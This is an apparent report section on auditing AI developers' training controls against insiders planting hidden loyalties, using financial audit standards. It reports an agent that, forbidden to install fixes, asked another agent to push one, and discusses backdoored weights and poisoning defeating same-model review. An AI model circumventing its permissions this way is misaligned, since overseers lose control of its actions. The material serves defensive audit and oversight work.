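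Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide possible audits into three layers covering the model, the systems around it and the company's governance. They expect audits of the surrounding systems to cost less than audits of models, because ordinary IT audit skills carry over, and to produce findings that stay current longer. Their examples mostly concern theft, misuse and incident response, but many of the access and logging controls would also protect training.

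### General IT controls

Many of the controls that an auditor would select are automated. A payment system, for example, might refuse to pay any invoice that does not match an approved order. A program applies the rule the same way every time, so auditors generally treat an automated control as less risky than one that a person performs. This holds only if the company's general IT controls also work. These are the controls over the computer systems themselves, and they fall into three groups:

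- Access controls determine who can use a system and what they can do in it, including who has administrator rights.
- Change management covers how staff propose, test, approve and install changes to programs and settings.
- Operations covers the day-to-day running of systems, including scheduled jobs, backups and responses to failures.

Every automated control depends on these general controls. Someone who can edit the payment program can remove the invoice check, and an administrator can alter the orders that the program compares with invoices. PCAOB's *AS 2110*, a standard on assessing risk, lists risks that auditors should understand, including unauthorized changes to programs and data, and IT staff gaining more privileges than their jobs require, which breaks down segregation of duties. KPMG says weak control over administrator access is a common theme in unfavorable assessments of financial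 controls, because an administrator can bypass other controls. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, calls the effect of general controls on individual business processes "pervasive".

Suppose the invented developer has a launch system that blocks large runs with unapproved code. Before relying on it, an auditor has to know who can administer it, who can change its program, and whether anyone can start a job on the same chips without going through it. *GAIT for IT General Control Deficiency Assessment* (2022), a guide for internal auditors, extends the top-down method to general controls. The auditor would test access and change management for the launch system, the code repository and the storage for saved models, but not for the meeting-room booking system.

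AS 2201 also allows benchmarking, in which the auditor relies on an earlier test of a fully automated control if nobody has changed the control since and the general controls still work. This suits purchased software that the company cannot modify. It would suit the hypothetical developer less well, because some of its 4,000 yearly changes to training code and settings might affect the checks themselves. A control can also depend on data, as a program that calculates interest depends on its table of rates. The launch system would depend in the same way on its list of approved code.

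### Two unapproved changes at xAI

In May 2025, for the second time that year, someone at xAI made an unapproved change to the system prompt (standing instructions) of its chatbot, Grok. Both incidents were failures of change management, though in deployment rather than training.

In February, users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change because they believed it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed the change after users complained.

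The "white genocide" replies followed in May. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that a change made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised further checks, and Newsday reported that the company would publish Grok's prompts so that the public could review every change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that xAI did not say who had made the change.

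In February, one person could change the prompt without asking anyone. In May, xAI had a review process, but its systems evidently accepted a change that had skipped it. An auditor would want to know which account made the change, how it bypassed review, and which other changes had done so the same way. xAI has not published this information, and its own statement is the main evidence for what happened.

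xAI could fix both problems by restoring the old text, because nobody had altered the model's weights. The incidents are therefore little evidence about xAI's controls over training, but they show that a written rule requiring review is a weak control if the system accepts unreviewed changes.

### Nine controls at an invented developer

The table below applies the top-down method to the invented developer. The material risk is that it releases a model with a hidden loyalty, and each row covers a point at which an insider could cause or conceal this. Several of the controls use digital fingerprints (cryptographic hashes), which are short strings of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different string.

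| Stage | What could go wrong | Control | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Someone slips doctored documents into a new dataset | A dataset needs a recorded source, a fingerprint and approval from someone who did not collect it | Head of data | Intake record with source, fingerprint and approver |
| Changes to the data mix | Someone makes the model see a small group of documents many more times | A second person approves each change, and software flags unusual repetition | Head of pretraining | Old and new settings, approvals and alerts |
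| Training code | Someone hides code that alters examples during a run | The repository rejects changes without approval from a qualified person other than the author | Head of training engineering | Change history with author, approver and test results |
| Reward signals and written behavioral rules | Someone edits the scoring program or the rules to favor one person | Two people approve, one from outside the team, after comparing scores on a fixed set of answers | Head of post-training | Both approvals and the score comparison |
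| Run launch | Someone starts a run with unapproved code, settings or data | The launch system checks all fingerprints, and the author cannot launch the run | Head of computing | Launch record with fingerprints and launcher |
| Access to saved models | Someone retrains a checkpoint and puts it back under its old name | The storage system blocks overwriting, and managers review access rights every month | Head of security | Access logs, permission lists and signed reviews |
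| Late fine-tuning | Someone adds a short training job after the final tests | Any further training cancels the release approval, and staff repeat the tests | Head of model testing | List of all jobs, with dates of tests and approvals |
| Match between approved and released model | Someone swaps the model between approval and release | The release system refuses a model whose fingerprint differs from the approved one | Head of deployment | Approved fingerprint and release log |
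| Log retention | Someone deletes the records of an earlier change | Systems copy logs at once to storage that training staff cannot alter | Head of internal audit | Retention settings and records of attempted deletions |

The owners could sign the lower-level certificates for their own parts of the pipeline. Senior executives might still override them, and an auditor would have to check whether the logs are reliable.

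The rows work best when tested as a chain. An auditor could start with the fingerprint of a released model, find the job that produced it, then trace the code, settings and data the job used and the approvals for each. The Cloud Security Alliance already tells auditors to look for "code-to-model lineage", which covers part of this chain, and to check for ways to detect unauthorized changes to settings. If the invented developer could not trace a released model back to a recorded job, that would be a serious finding even without any sign of tampering.

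However, if a reviewer approved a doctored dataset at intake, every later fingerprint check would still pass.

The choice of control also depends on what each control can detect. Suppose an insider at the invented developer changed the data mix so that the model trained on a group of 10,000 documents 20 times each instead of once. Counting repeats, that would be 200,000 documents, or about 0.02 percent of a single pass through one billion documents. An alert for sources whose share of the mix rose by a percentage point would miss this change, but an alert for any source used more than five times would catch it. Similarly, AS 2201 says that some company-wide controls monitor the business too broadly to catch a particular misstatement.

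### One change from author to launcher

Most rows of the table involve segregation of duties. Suppose an engineer at the invented developer wants to change the scoring program to give the model less reward for long answers.

The engineer, as author, writes and submits the change but cannot add it to the shared code. The repository assigns a reviewer from a list of people who understand the scoring program, so the author cannot choose a friend. The reviewer reads the change, looks at how it affects scores on the fixed set of answers, and approves that exact version. Any later edit by the author voids the approval. Because this change affects rewards, someone outside the post-training team must also approve it. A launcher in the computing department then starts the run. The launcher chooses when to start and which machines to use but cannot edit the code. The launch system checks that the code's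 fingerprint matches the approved version.

None of these people could easily tamper with the reward on their own. The author cannot approve the change, the reviewers cannot alter it, and the launcher can only run what others have approved. Someone who wanted to plant a loyalty in the model would need accomplices or a change that looked harmless to both reviewers.

The arrangement fails if one person holds several of the roles. An author with administrator rights to the repository could approve their own change from another account or turn off the approval requirement, so an auditor should compare the permissions people actually have with the roles on the organization chart. If only three people understand the scoring program well enough to review it, they will constantly approve each other's work and may stop reading it closely.

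### When AI agents write and review the code

This example assumes a person writes the change, which is becoming unusual. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amended filing, adds that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work.

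Claude also does much of the reviewing. The team behind Anthropic's coding tool looks for the least human review that does not increase incidents or the number of changes it has to reverse, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), a post written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt. The process seems to work by that measure. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, reports that the number of accepted changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40 percent.

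But a team only reverses a change after someone notices a problem. If an insider successfully planted a loyalty, nobody would notice, so the figures would look just as good. The measure is reasonable for a coding tool but would be a poor guide to how much human review training code needs.

Segregation of duties works among people partly because they have different interests. A code author who needs an accomplice has to approach a colleague, who might refuse or report the request. Two agents that run on the same model have the same weights, so if an insider had given that model a hidden loyalty, the agent that wrote the code and the agent that reviewed it could both share that loyalty. Neither would need to recruit the other.

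Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, takes a more favorable view in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Clinton argues that several review agents with narrow tasks do not share blind spots, and that one can catch another that makes a mistake or comes under an attacker's control. This is plausible for attacks that reach an agent through what it reads, because an agent that has not read a web page containing a malicious instruction can still review the code normally. It is less convincing for a loyalty in the weights, because every copy of the model would carry it.

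Using a different company's model as a reviewer might help. Paddo found 51 cases in which a second model had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and the second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one developer's records of ordinary bugs, not sabotage, and they do not show how many of the bugs a second review by Claude would have caught. Still, they suggest that a second model can find many problems in changes the first has approved. The same person should not control both models' instructions, since that person could tell the reviewer what to ignore.

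Agents can also get around a separation of duties by asking other agents to act for them. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that was allowed to investigate incidents but not to install fixes. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent on the company's chat system, unprompted, and asked it to push a fix. A human reviewer caught the request. Clinton concludes that companies should limit what agents can access and do, including which other agents they can reach, rather than rely on instructions to the agents. An auditor who checked only the first agent's permissions would not have seen that it could ask another agent to push the fix.

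A simpler problem is that one engineer may control both the writing and the approval. Clinton writes that human engineers now focus on directing the work and giving final approval. If the same engineer tells an agent what to write and then approves it, the log lists two names, but only one person has made any decisions. The invented developer's rule should therefore treat whoever instructed the agent as the author and require someone else's approval.

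The human approver also has to understand the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to the Claude Code team, nobody keeps a complete picture of its code in their head. An approver can judge a small change without knowing the whole program, but a loyalty could depend on several changes that each look harmless.

Human review of every training change may still be affordable. The invented developer makes 4,000 changes a year, or about 16 per working day. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take eight hours a day, which is one full-time job. If the number of changes grew 45-fold, as Anthropic's daily code per engineer did, the developer would need about 45 full-time reviewers. That would be expensive, but perhaps affordable for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips. The developer could also reserve human review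 for changes that might reach a released model and let agents review the rest.

Anthropic already applies something like this to its code in general. Clinton says the company sorts code by risk, requires strict human approval for some entire codebases, and has people review a sample of the automated approvals. He does not say whether those codebases include the training code. He lists manipulated agents, contaminated outside software and ordinary security flaws as threats, but does not list an employee who tampers with training.

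Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a tool that could enforce stricter rules for selected code. A policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository and where Claude may give approval. When several rules apply, the tool uses the strictest. A developer could, for example, require two human approvers for changes to the scoring program. An auditor would then have to test who can edit the policy file or switch the tool off, because this automated control also depends on general IT controls.

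### Controls at outside suppliers

Other companies operate some of the controls that protect training. Suppose the hypothetical developer rents its computers from a cloud provider and buys 200,000 example answers from a data vendor. Employees of either supplier might be able to tamper with the model.

In a SOC 2 report, a company can treat a supplier in two ways. Under the carve-out method, the company's description names the supplier's service and the types of controls the company expects the supplier to have, but the auditor does not test those controls. METR's report treated Amazon Web Services this way. Under the inclusive method, the description also covers the supplier's relevant controls, the supplier's managers sign their own assertion, and the auditor tests the supplier's controls.

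The inclusive method gives readers more assurance, but it needs the supplier's cooperation. A large cloud provider is unlikely to admit every customer's auditor to its data centers, so the hypothetical developer would probably have to carve out the provider and rely on the provider's own SOC 2 report. A small data vendor that depends on the developer's business might agree to the inclusive method.

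Sarbanes-Oxley audits are stricter about suppliers than SOC 2 reports, which can carve out, or exclude, a supplier's controls. If a supplier's service is part of a company's financial information system, AS 2201 requires the auditor to consider the supplier's activities when deciding what evidence she needs. She may use a report by the supplier's auditor but cannot refer to it in her opinion, so she takes responsibility for the conclusion. A training attestation would be more useful if it followed this approach, because a carve-out leaves readers to find and assess the supplier's report themselves.

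Under AS 2201, the auditor judges such a report by the systems and controls it covers, the test results and the dates. A Type 1 report would not be enough. Suppose the cloud provider's report ended on September 30, while the invented developer's assertion ran to December 31. If the developer spread its 40 large runs evenly over the year, about ten would fall in the three uncovered months. The auditor would have to ask what had changed at the provider since September and might need to run more tests.

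The provider's report would also list the controls the provider leaves to its customers. The provider can make sure that only authorized accounts reach a machine, but the developer decides which accounts to authorize. The developer must also remove people who leave, protect its encryption keys and turn on the logs it wants to keep. If it neglects these tasks, its models can be exposed even though the provider's report is clean. AS 2201 therefore requires the auditor to check that the company applies the controls left to it.

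The data vendor's SOC 2 report, if it has one, probably won't cover whether one of its contractors wrote answers that subtly favor a particular person. Carving the vendor out of the audit would leave this risk untested.

AS 2201 allows the auditor to instead test the developer's own checks on what the vendor delivers. The invented developer's staff could redo some of the vendor's work and compare the results. They could also check the files that arrived against the vendor's list. If they recorded which contractor wrote each answer, they could remove everything by a contractor they later suspected.

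These checks should catch careless work and swapped files, but they might miss a set of doctored answers that each look reasonable. The developer could also limit how many answers each contractor writes. In the poisoning experiment, 250 doctored examples were enough to plant a much simpler trigger. If 250 were also enough to plant a loyalty, the limit would have to be lower than that, and the vendor would need more than 800 contractors to write the 200,000 answers.

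## Testing design, and the risk that senior managers override the controls

An auditor tests a control's design before its operation, because there is little point in checking how often staff followed a control that would not prevent or catch tampering. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, a walkthrough usually provides enough evidence to judge design.

### Following one fine-tuning change

In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one item through the company from start to finish, using the same documents and software as the staff. In a financial audit, the item might be a single sale, from the customer's order to the entry in the ledger. The auditor questions the people who handle the item, watches them work, reads the records and repeats some of the checks. Because a walkthrough takes judgment, she must do it herself or supervise whoever does.

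Suppose that in September the invented developer fine-tuned its main model on 2,000 new example answers, because customers had complained that it refused ordinary questions about contract law. An auditor could follow that change in six steps:

1. She reads the original request and asks the engineer who wanted the change and why. She also asks whether work ever starts without a written request, for example after a message from an executive.
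2. She finds the intake record for the 2,000 answers, calculates the file's fingerprint herself and compares it with the recorded one. The person who approved the dataset tells her that he read 100 answers and ran a safety filter over the rest.
3. She asks the reviewer of the training settings to explain what the change does. She also asks what the reviewer would do about a change that seemed wrong, and when the reviewer last rejected one.
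4. She has the engineer submit a similar change without approval in a test copy of the repository, and watches whether the system rejects it.
5. She compares the fingerprints in the launch record with the approved code, settings and data. She then traces the resulting checkpoint through testing to the model that customers use.
6. She asks what happens when a control fails. If the launch system goes down at night, can someone start a run by hand? Who finds out, and who checks the run afterward?

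AS 2201 encourages questions that go beyond the single item, because they can reveal a missing control. At the last step, for example, an administrator might mention starting two runs by hand in August. The records of the September change would not have shown this, but the auditor would now know of a way around the fingerprint check.

A walkthrough can show that a control is missing or badly designed. But it covers only one of the year's 4,000 changes, so it provides little evidence of how consistently staff followed the controls.

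### How a two-person approval can fail

The approval record for the September change would show two names, two dates and matching fingerprints. The control could still be badly designed.

The reviewer may not understand the change. A rule that lets any engineer approve any change has a design flaw, because someone who maintains the billing software could approve new training settings. If the rule requires a qualified reviewer and an unqualified one signs anyway, the design may be fine, but the control did not operate as intended. Under AS 2201, when a company has too few employees to separate duties fully, the auditor should judge whether its alternative controls work. A developer with too few qualified reviewers could, for instance, pay an outside specialist to review the most sensitive changes.

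Even an expert reviewer may not be enough for training data, because data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Requiring approval of the 2,000 answers would probably stop crude tampering, such as answers that openly praise one politician, but approval would be weak evidence against anything subtler. The auditor should therefore look for a second control, such as comparing the model's behavior before and after the change on topics unrelated to contract law.

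The reviewer may also report to the author. If the head of post-training writes a change and asks a junior engineer to approve it, the engineer may feel unable to refuse. The approval would look the same in the log as any other. The developer could configure the repository to assign reviewers from outside the author's part of the company, and the auditor could check this against the organization chart. This would not help if the chief executive wanted the change, since everyone ultimately reports to them.

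An administrator may be able to switch off the approval requirement, make a change and switch the requirement back on. If the system records this and someone outside the administrator's team reads the record, the company could still detect the change. But if someone reads the record only once a month and fine-tuning takes two days, customers could be using the altered model for weeks before anyone notices.

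### Collusion and management override

Better design can reduce these problems, but it cannot remove two recognized limits of internal control. One is collusion, in which people with separate duties cooperate to get around a control. The other is management override, in which senior managers set aside controls that bind everyone else.

The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the standard on fraud in financial audits, describes managers as uniquely able to commit fraud. They can change records themselves, or order or ask employees to help, while the controls still appear to work. Employees who collude can also defeat a walkthrough by giving the auditor the same false explanation.

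An executive may not need willing accomplices. The invented developer's chief executive could tell the author, the reviewers and the launcher that a change was part of a confidential project for a government customer. Each of them might then do their part in good faith. The log would contain a full set of approvals from people who did not know what they were helping to do.

Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, examined 347 US public companies that the SEC accused of accounting fraud in 1998–2007. The SEC named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both as involved in 89 percent of the cases, compared with 83 percent in an earlier study of frauds from 1987–1997. These are mostly allegations. Within two years of the end of the SEC's investigation, prosecutors had indicted about 20 percent of the chief executives and chief financial officers,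 and courts had convicted just over 10 percent.

Most of those frauds predate Sarbanes-Oxley, but later data also show many charges against senior executives. The Journal of Accountancy reported that 25 percent of the SEC's fraud charges in 2008–2014 were against chief financial officers and 14 percent were against chief executives. These percentages are not comparable with the 89 percent, because they are shares of charges and one fraud can lead to several charges. Anti-Fraud Collaboration's *Mitigating the Risk of Common Fraud Schemes* (2021) covers 204 SEC enforcement actions from January 2014 to June 2019. In those actions, the SEC charged chief financial officers more often than any other employees, followed by chief executives.

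Executives account for a far smaller share of workplace fraud overall. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, collects cases from the investigators who worked on them. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Owners and executives committed 16 percent of these frauds. About 90 percent of the cases involved theft or misuse of company assets, and only 6 percent involved false financial statements.

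The gap makes sense, because almost any employee can steal something, but few can falsify a large company's published profits. A hidden loyalty could resemble either kind of fraud. A junior engineer who takes a bribe to plant one is more like an employee who steals, while a chief executive who plants one to gain political power is more like an executive who falsifies the accounts. The studies do not show how likely either is at an AI developer. They cover only discovered frauds, and Beasley and colleagues believe that the vast majority of public companies reported honestly. But the studies suggest that an auditor should not design her tests as if only junior staff might tamper.

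In the ACFE data, needing an accomplice also does not appear to be a reliable barrier to fraud. Two or more people took part in 49 percent of the frauds, although the data exclude anyone who gave up because they could not find a partner. Frauds by executives lasted a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. In 23 months, the invented developer would carry out about 77 large training runs.

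Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), an American technology company, shows how a whole team can become involved. Anti-Fraud Collaboration recounts that CSC's finance director told colleagues in 2009 that its largest contract, with Britain's National Health Service, would bring in over $1 billion less than its $5.4 billion target. According to the SEC, he then led a "gap closing" exercise in which his team changed the assumptions in its forecasts to hide the lost profit. The SEC also accused the chief executive of using improper accounting models for the contract. CSC paid $190 million to settle the case. Requiring a second team member to approve each assumption would probably have made little difference.

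### Looking for signs of override

Senior managers can override controls even when the controls seem to work, so AS 2401 calls for three procedures aimed at override. The last column of this table lists a possible equivalent of each for AI training.

| Procedure in a financial audit | Warning signs | Equivalent for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Examine unusual journal entries (direct entries in the ledger) | Someone who rarely makes entries made one, or an entry came at the end of the period with little explanation | Examine changes that came from rarely used accounts, just before a release, or through an emergency procedure |
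| Compare last year's estimates with what happened | Management's errors all lean in one direction | Compare what staff predicted a change would do with what it did, and check whether exceptions to the rules favor one person or project |
| Ask about the purpose of odd transactions | A deal is needlessly complex, involves an undisclosed related party or is soon reversed | Ask about training jobs with no clear purpose, data vendors with ties to an executive, and checkpoints that someone replaced and later restored |

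The first procedure is the easiest to apply to AI training. Suppose that 60 of the hypothetical developer's 4,000 changes went through an emergency procedure, and another 15 came from accounts that made fewer than five changes all year. The auditor could examine all 75. An executive's change would stand out if it came from their own account, but not if they had asked a regular engineer to submit it.

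This procedure works only if the list of changes is complete, and financial auditors often neglect to check that. King & Spalding's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025), a law firm's summary of guidance from the PCAOB's staff, lists common failings the staff found in audits. Some auditors had not tested whether their list of journal entries was complete. Others had not tested any of the entries that met their own criteria for possible fraud. An auditor of AI training could make the same mistakes, and her list might omit changes made outside the code repository.

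Comparing past estimates with results works less well for training. If a company predicted $2 million in unpaid customer bills and the total was $5 million, the auditor can see the error. A model with a hidden loyalty might behave as staff predicted until a rare situation triggered that loyalty, so the auditor might have no error to find.

Asking about unusual transactions may be the most useful procedure for detecting overrides by executives, because an executive who does not write training code has to ask someone else for anything unusual, such as an extra training job or a new data supplier. In the example of the confidential government project, the auditor could ask to see the contract and then contact the customer. AS 2401 suggests similar steps, such as checking an explanation against the underlying documents and confirming terms with customers.

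AS 2401 also suggests surprise visits, for example to count inventory on a date the company does not expect. An auditor of AI training could arrive unannounced, pick a released model and ask staff that same day to trace it back to its training data. This would give an executive less time to prepare false records. In the ACFE data, the median loss was 50 percent lower at organizations that used surprise audits, although those organizations may have been better run in other ways.

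None of this guarantees that an auditor will find an override. Under AS 2401, even a properly planned and performed audit may miss a fraud, partly because the auditor may unknowingly rely on false evidence.

### Who can stop a chief executive?

Developers can also make controls harder to override by requiring approvals that no executive can waive alone, giving an independent board committee oversight of training, having internal auditors report to the board, and protecting whistleblowers. But these measures offer much less protection if the people who might tamper also control the board. For example, the invented developer's three founders, one of whom is the chief executive, might hold a majority of the shareholder votes and be able to appoint or remove any director.

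The developer could require three of five keyholders, from different departments, to approve any exception to its training controls. Its systems would block a training run that needed an exception until three keyholders had approved it. A chief executive acting alone would have to persuade or deceive at least three people, any of whom might object. The rule would offer little protection if the chief executive could dismiss a keyholder and appoint a friend, so the developer should also delay such replacements and notify the auditor of them. However, the founders could hold three of the keys themselves or have the board abolish the rule. The auditor could report either action but not prevent it.

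An independent board committee could approve the keyholders and question executives about exceptions. The voluntary White House Accord that Mascellino describes also includes such a committee. AS 2201 treats ineffective oversight by a company's audit committee as a sign of a material weakness, so an auditor must judge whether the committee is effective, which is harder than confirming that it exists. Beasley and colleagues found few differences between the boards of companies accused of fraud and those of similar companies that were not, and some of the differences were the opposite of what people might expect. At the invented developer, even a director with no financial ties to the founders would owe them the board seat, and they could replace a director who asked for the training logs.

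Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check a company's risk management and controls. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that internal auditors could give an AI developer's board a more accurate picture of the company's risks. They should be independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. An outside auditor can use some of their work.

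WorldCom shows why it matters whom internal auditors report to. When they began investigating the false entries there, the chief financial officer, who had some authority over their department, asked the head of internal audit to postpone the work. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead. If he had controlled the board, she would have had nobody inside the company to turn to. At the invented developer, reporting to the board would in effect mean reporting to the founders.

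Schuett acknowledges that senior management can "capture" internal auditors, and Gomez and colleagues point out that internal auditors are hard to keep independent at fast-moving, founder-led companies. One option they consider is a mixed team, with an internal head of audit and outside specialists. The outsiders might find it easier to report bad news because their careers depend less on the founders, though the founders could still end their contract.

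Gomez and colleagues also note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires the developers that sign it to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The developer chooses who does the assessment. This requirement would help a board that wanted to know about tampering, but not if the people who controlled the board were responsible for it.

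Whistleblowing is the only one of these measures that does not have to go through the board. Tips exposed 43 percent of the fraud cases in the ACFE data, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. An engineer at the invented developer who suspected the founders could, in principle, go to a regulator or the outside auditor.

But existing legal protection may not cover that engineer. Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires the audit committees of listed companies to accept confidential, anonymous complaints from employees, but only about accounting and auditing. Section 806 protects employees of public companies from retaliation if they report suspected securities fraud and certain related offenses. Secretly training a model to favor the company's founders would not clearly fall under either section. Developers or lawmakers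 would have to extend the protection to reports of tampering with training, and specify who outside the company may receive confidential technical evidence.

Even a well-protected engineer has to notice that something is wrong. In the example of the confidential government project, each employee saw only one part of a change that seemed legitimate. As AI agents take over more of the work, fewer employees will see any part of it.

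### When a harmful goal has proper approval

A harmful change can also follow every company rule, unlike the tampering discussed so far. Suppose the invented developer's founders openly propose to their staff that the model recommend suppliers the founders own whenever a government official asks for advice on a public contract. The head of post-training adds this to the written behavioral rules. Two qualified reviewers understand and approve the addition, the launch system matches every fingerprint, and the developer releases the model without telling its customers about the change.

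An auditor testing controls would pass this change, even though the model would secretly serve three people at the expense of its users. Nobody bypassed an approval, so the auditor would find no deviations. The hypothetical developer's managers could truthfully assert that someone other than the author had approved every change.

Whether an order is an override or an authorized exception also depends on the company's own rules. If the rules require two reviewers and the chief executive orders staff to skip them, that is an override, unless the rules also allow the chief executive to waive any review. An auditor who tests the design should therefore check whether the rules limit what the chief executive can approve. If they don't, she should treat the missing limit as a design deficiency, even if the chief executive has never used that power.

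Finance has a partial solution to this problem, because companies do not write their own accounting rules. WorldCom's senior finance executives approved the entries that recorded ordinary costs as investments, but their approval did not make the entries correct. An auditor of AI training has no comparable outside rules about which goals are acceptable.

A developer could narrow the gap by publishing all the goals it trains its models to pursue and asserting that it trained them toward no others. The founders' secret preference for their own suppliers would then make the assertion false, no matter how many people had approved the preference. If they published the preference instead, customers and governments could decide whether to use the model. But the founders could still publish a goal as vague as "support the company's mission", and an auditor would struggle to show that favoring their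 suppliers went beyond that goal.

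## Testing operation by sampling, and what a sample can miss

A well-designed control protects nothing if staff skip it, so after testing the design, the auditor tests the control's operation. She usually checks a few dozen instances and draws a conclusion about the rest. This works well for detecting ordinary carelessness, but it is likely to miss a single act of sabotage.

### Four kinds of test

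Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, auditors test a control's operation through inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance, in order from weakest evidence to strongest. An auditor might use these methods to check whether a second person at the invented developer reviews every change to training code.

- Inquiry means asking people. She asks reviewers what they check and how often they turn a change down.
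- Observation means watching them. She sits beside a reviewer while he works through a change.
- Inspection means examining records. She selects past changes and looks for the approval of each, its date and the approver's name.
- Reperformance means carrying out the control again. She takes a change that a reviewer approved, reads the code, repeats the comparison of scores and sees whether she would have made the same decision.

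Under AS 2201, inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. A reviewer may describe the rule instead of what he did, be unaware of exceptions, or lie. Observation is somewhat better, but people tend to be more careful when an auditor is watching. Inspection can cover the whole year, but an approval in the log shows only that somebody clicked a button. Reperformance is the only one of the four methods that tests how well the review was done, and for training code it requires an auditor, or a specialist working for her, who understands such code.

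Under AS 2201, the auditor also cannot infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts, so she has to test it even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. The same rule makes sense for AI training, because a model's passing its behavioral tests is little evidence that anyone read the changes that went into it.

Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, sampling generally does not apply to controls that depend mainly on segregation of duties or that leave no written evidence. For example, to find out whether code authors at the invented developer can launch their own runs, the auditor would compare two lists of permissions and ask an author to try. This would be a better test than sampling 25 past launches.

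### Customary sample sizes

No regulation fixes the number of items an auditor must test. COSO, the SEC and the PCAOB provide little concrete guidance, according to O'Reilly's handbook chapter *Evidence and Testing*. In practice, auditors rely on a sampling guide from the AICPA, although it is not officially authoritative for audits of public companies. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023), a study by Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, compared the guide with the methods of seven large firms.

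| How often the control runs | AICPA guide | Seven firms | Example at the invented developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 2 | 1–3 | Report to the board on exceptions to the controls |
| Monthly | 2–4 | 2–4 | Managers' review of access rights |
| Weekly | 5–9 | 4–11 | Approval of large runs (40 a year) |
| Many times a day | From statistical tables | 10–60 | Approval of changes to code and settings (about 16 per working day) |

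Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory* lists similar sample sizes, with two items for a monthly control, eight for a weekly one and 30 for one that runs daily or more often. It also warns that controls at large, well-known companies often turn out to have exceptions, even though auditors expected a clean sample to represent the whole year. Wolters Kluwer sells audit software, so it has an interest in making this point.

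The customary sample sizes make little sense for the smaller populations in AI training. If someone tampered with one of the hypothetical developer's 40 large runs, a sample of five to nine runs would include it only 13 to 23 percent of the time. Checking the approvals for all 40 would take a few more days at most, so the auditor should check them all, along with all 12 monthly reviews of access rights.

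Automated controls need fewer tests than controls that people perform, because a program applies its rule the same way every time. An auditor may test the program once for each kind of case, for example by submitting one approved change and one unapproved change. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed six large accounting firms for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* and found that the firms sample automated controls less often than manual ones.

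A test in October would not reveal that an administrator had switched the check off for an hour in May, so the auditor should also review the full history of the program's code and settings for the year.

### What a clean sample supports

The sample sizes for frequent controls come from a short calculation using two numbers the auditor chooses, the tolerable rate and the risk. The tolerable rate is the highest rate of deviations she could accept and still rely on the control as planned. The risk is the chance she accepts that a sample will show no deviations even though the true rate is that high. The PCAOB's sampling standard suggests a tolerable rate of 5 percent or less if she relies heavily on the sample, or 10 percent or more if she relies less on the control or has other evidence for it. It suggests a risk of 5 to 10 percent.

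Suppose that 5 percent of changes lack an approval. A change picked at random then has a 95 percent chance of being clean. The chance that two are both clean is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that *n* are all clean is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. (This treats each pick as independent, which is close enough if the population is much larger than the sample.) The auditor needs a sample large enough to make this chance no greater than the risk she accepts:

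(1 − tolerable rate)ⁿ ≤ risk

She can solve this by taking the natural logarithm of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − tolerable rate). That number is negative, so the inequality reverses, and the smallest sufficient sample is

n = ln(risk) / ln(1 − tolerable rate)

rounded up to a whole number. With a risk of 5 percent and a tolerable rate of 5 percent, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so she needs 59 items. With both at 10 percent, it gives −2.303 / −0.1054 = 21.9, so she needs 22. These are also the two ends of the range that Christensen and colleagues calculated from the firms' answers. The formula assumes that the auditor finds no deviations at all, which is how the firms usually plan their tests.

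The same calculation can be reversed to find the highest deviation rate consistent with a sample. If an auditor tests 25 items and finds no deviations, that rate is 1 − 0.10^(1/25), or about 8.8 percent, at 90 percent confidence. For the invented developer's 4,000 changes, this would allow about 350 unapproved changes, or nearly one a day.

Finding even one deviation weakens the conclusion that a control works. Two of the firms that the FRC reviewed let staff plan for one deviation when testing a frequent control, but they then require a sample of 40 items instead of 25. In an example from the PCAOB's sampling standard, finding no deviations in 60 items supports the conclusion that the true rate is within the tolerable rate of 5 percent, but finding two may not. This is because a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer deviations about 42 percent of the time if the true rate were 5 percent.

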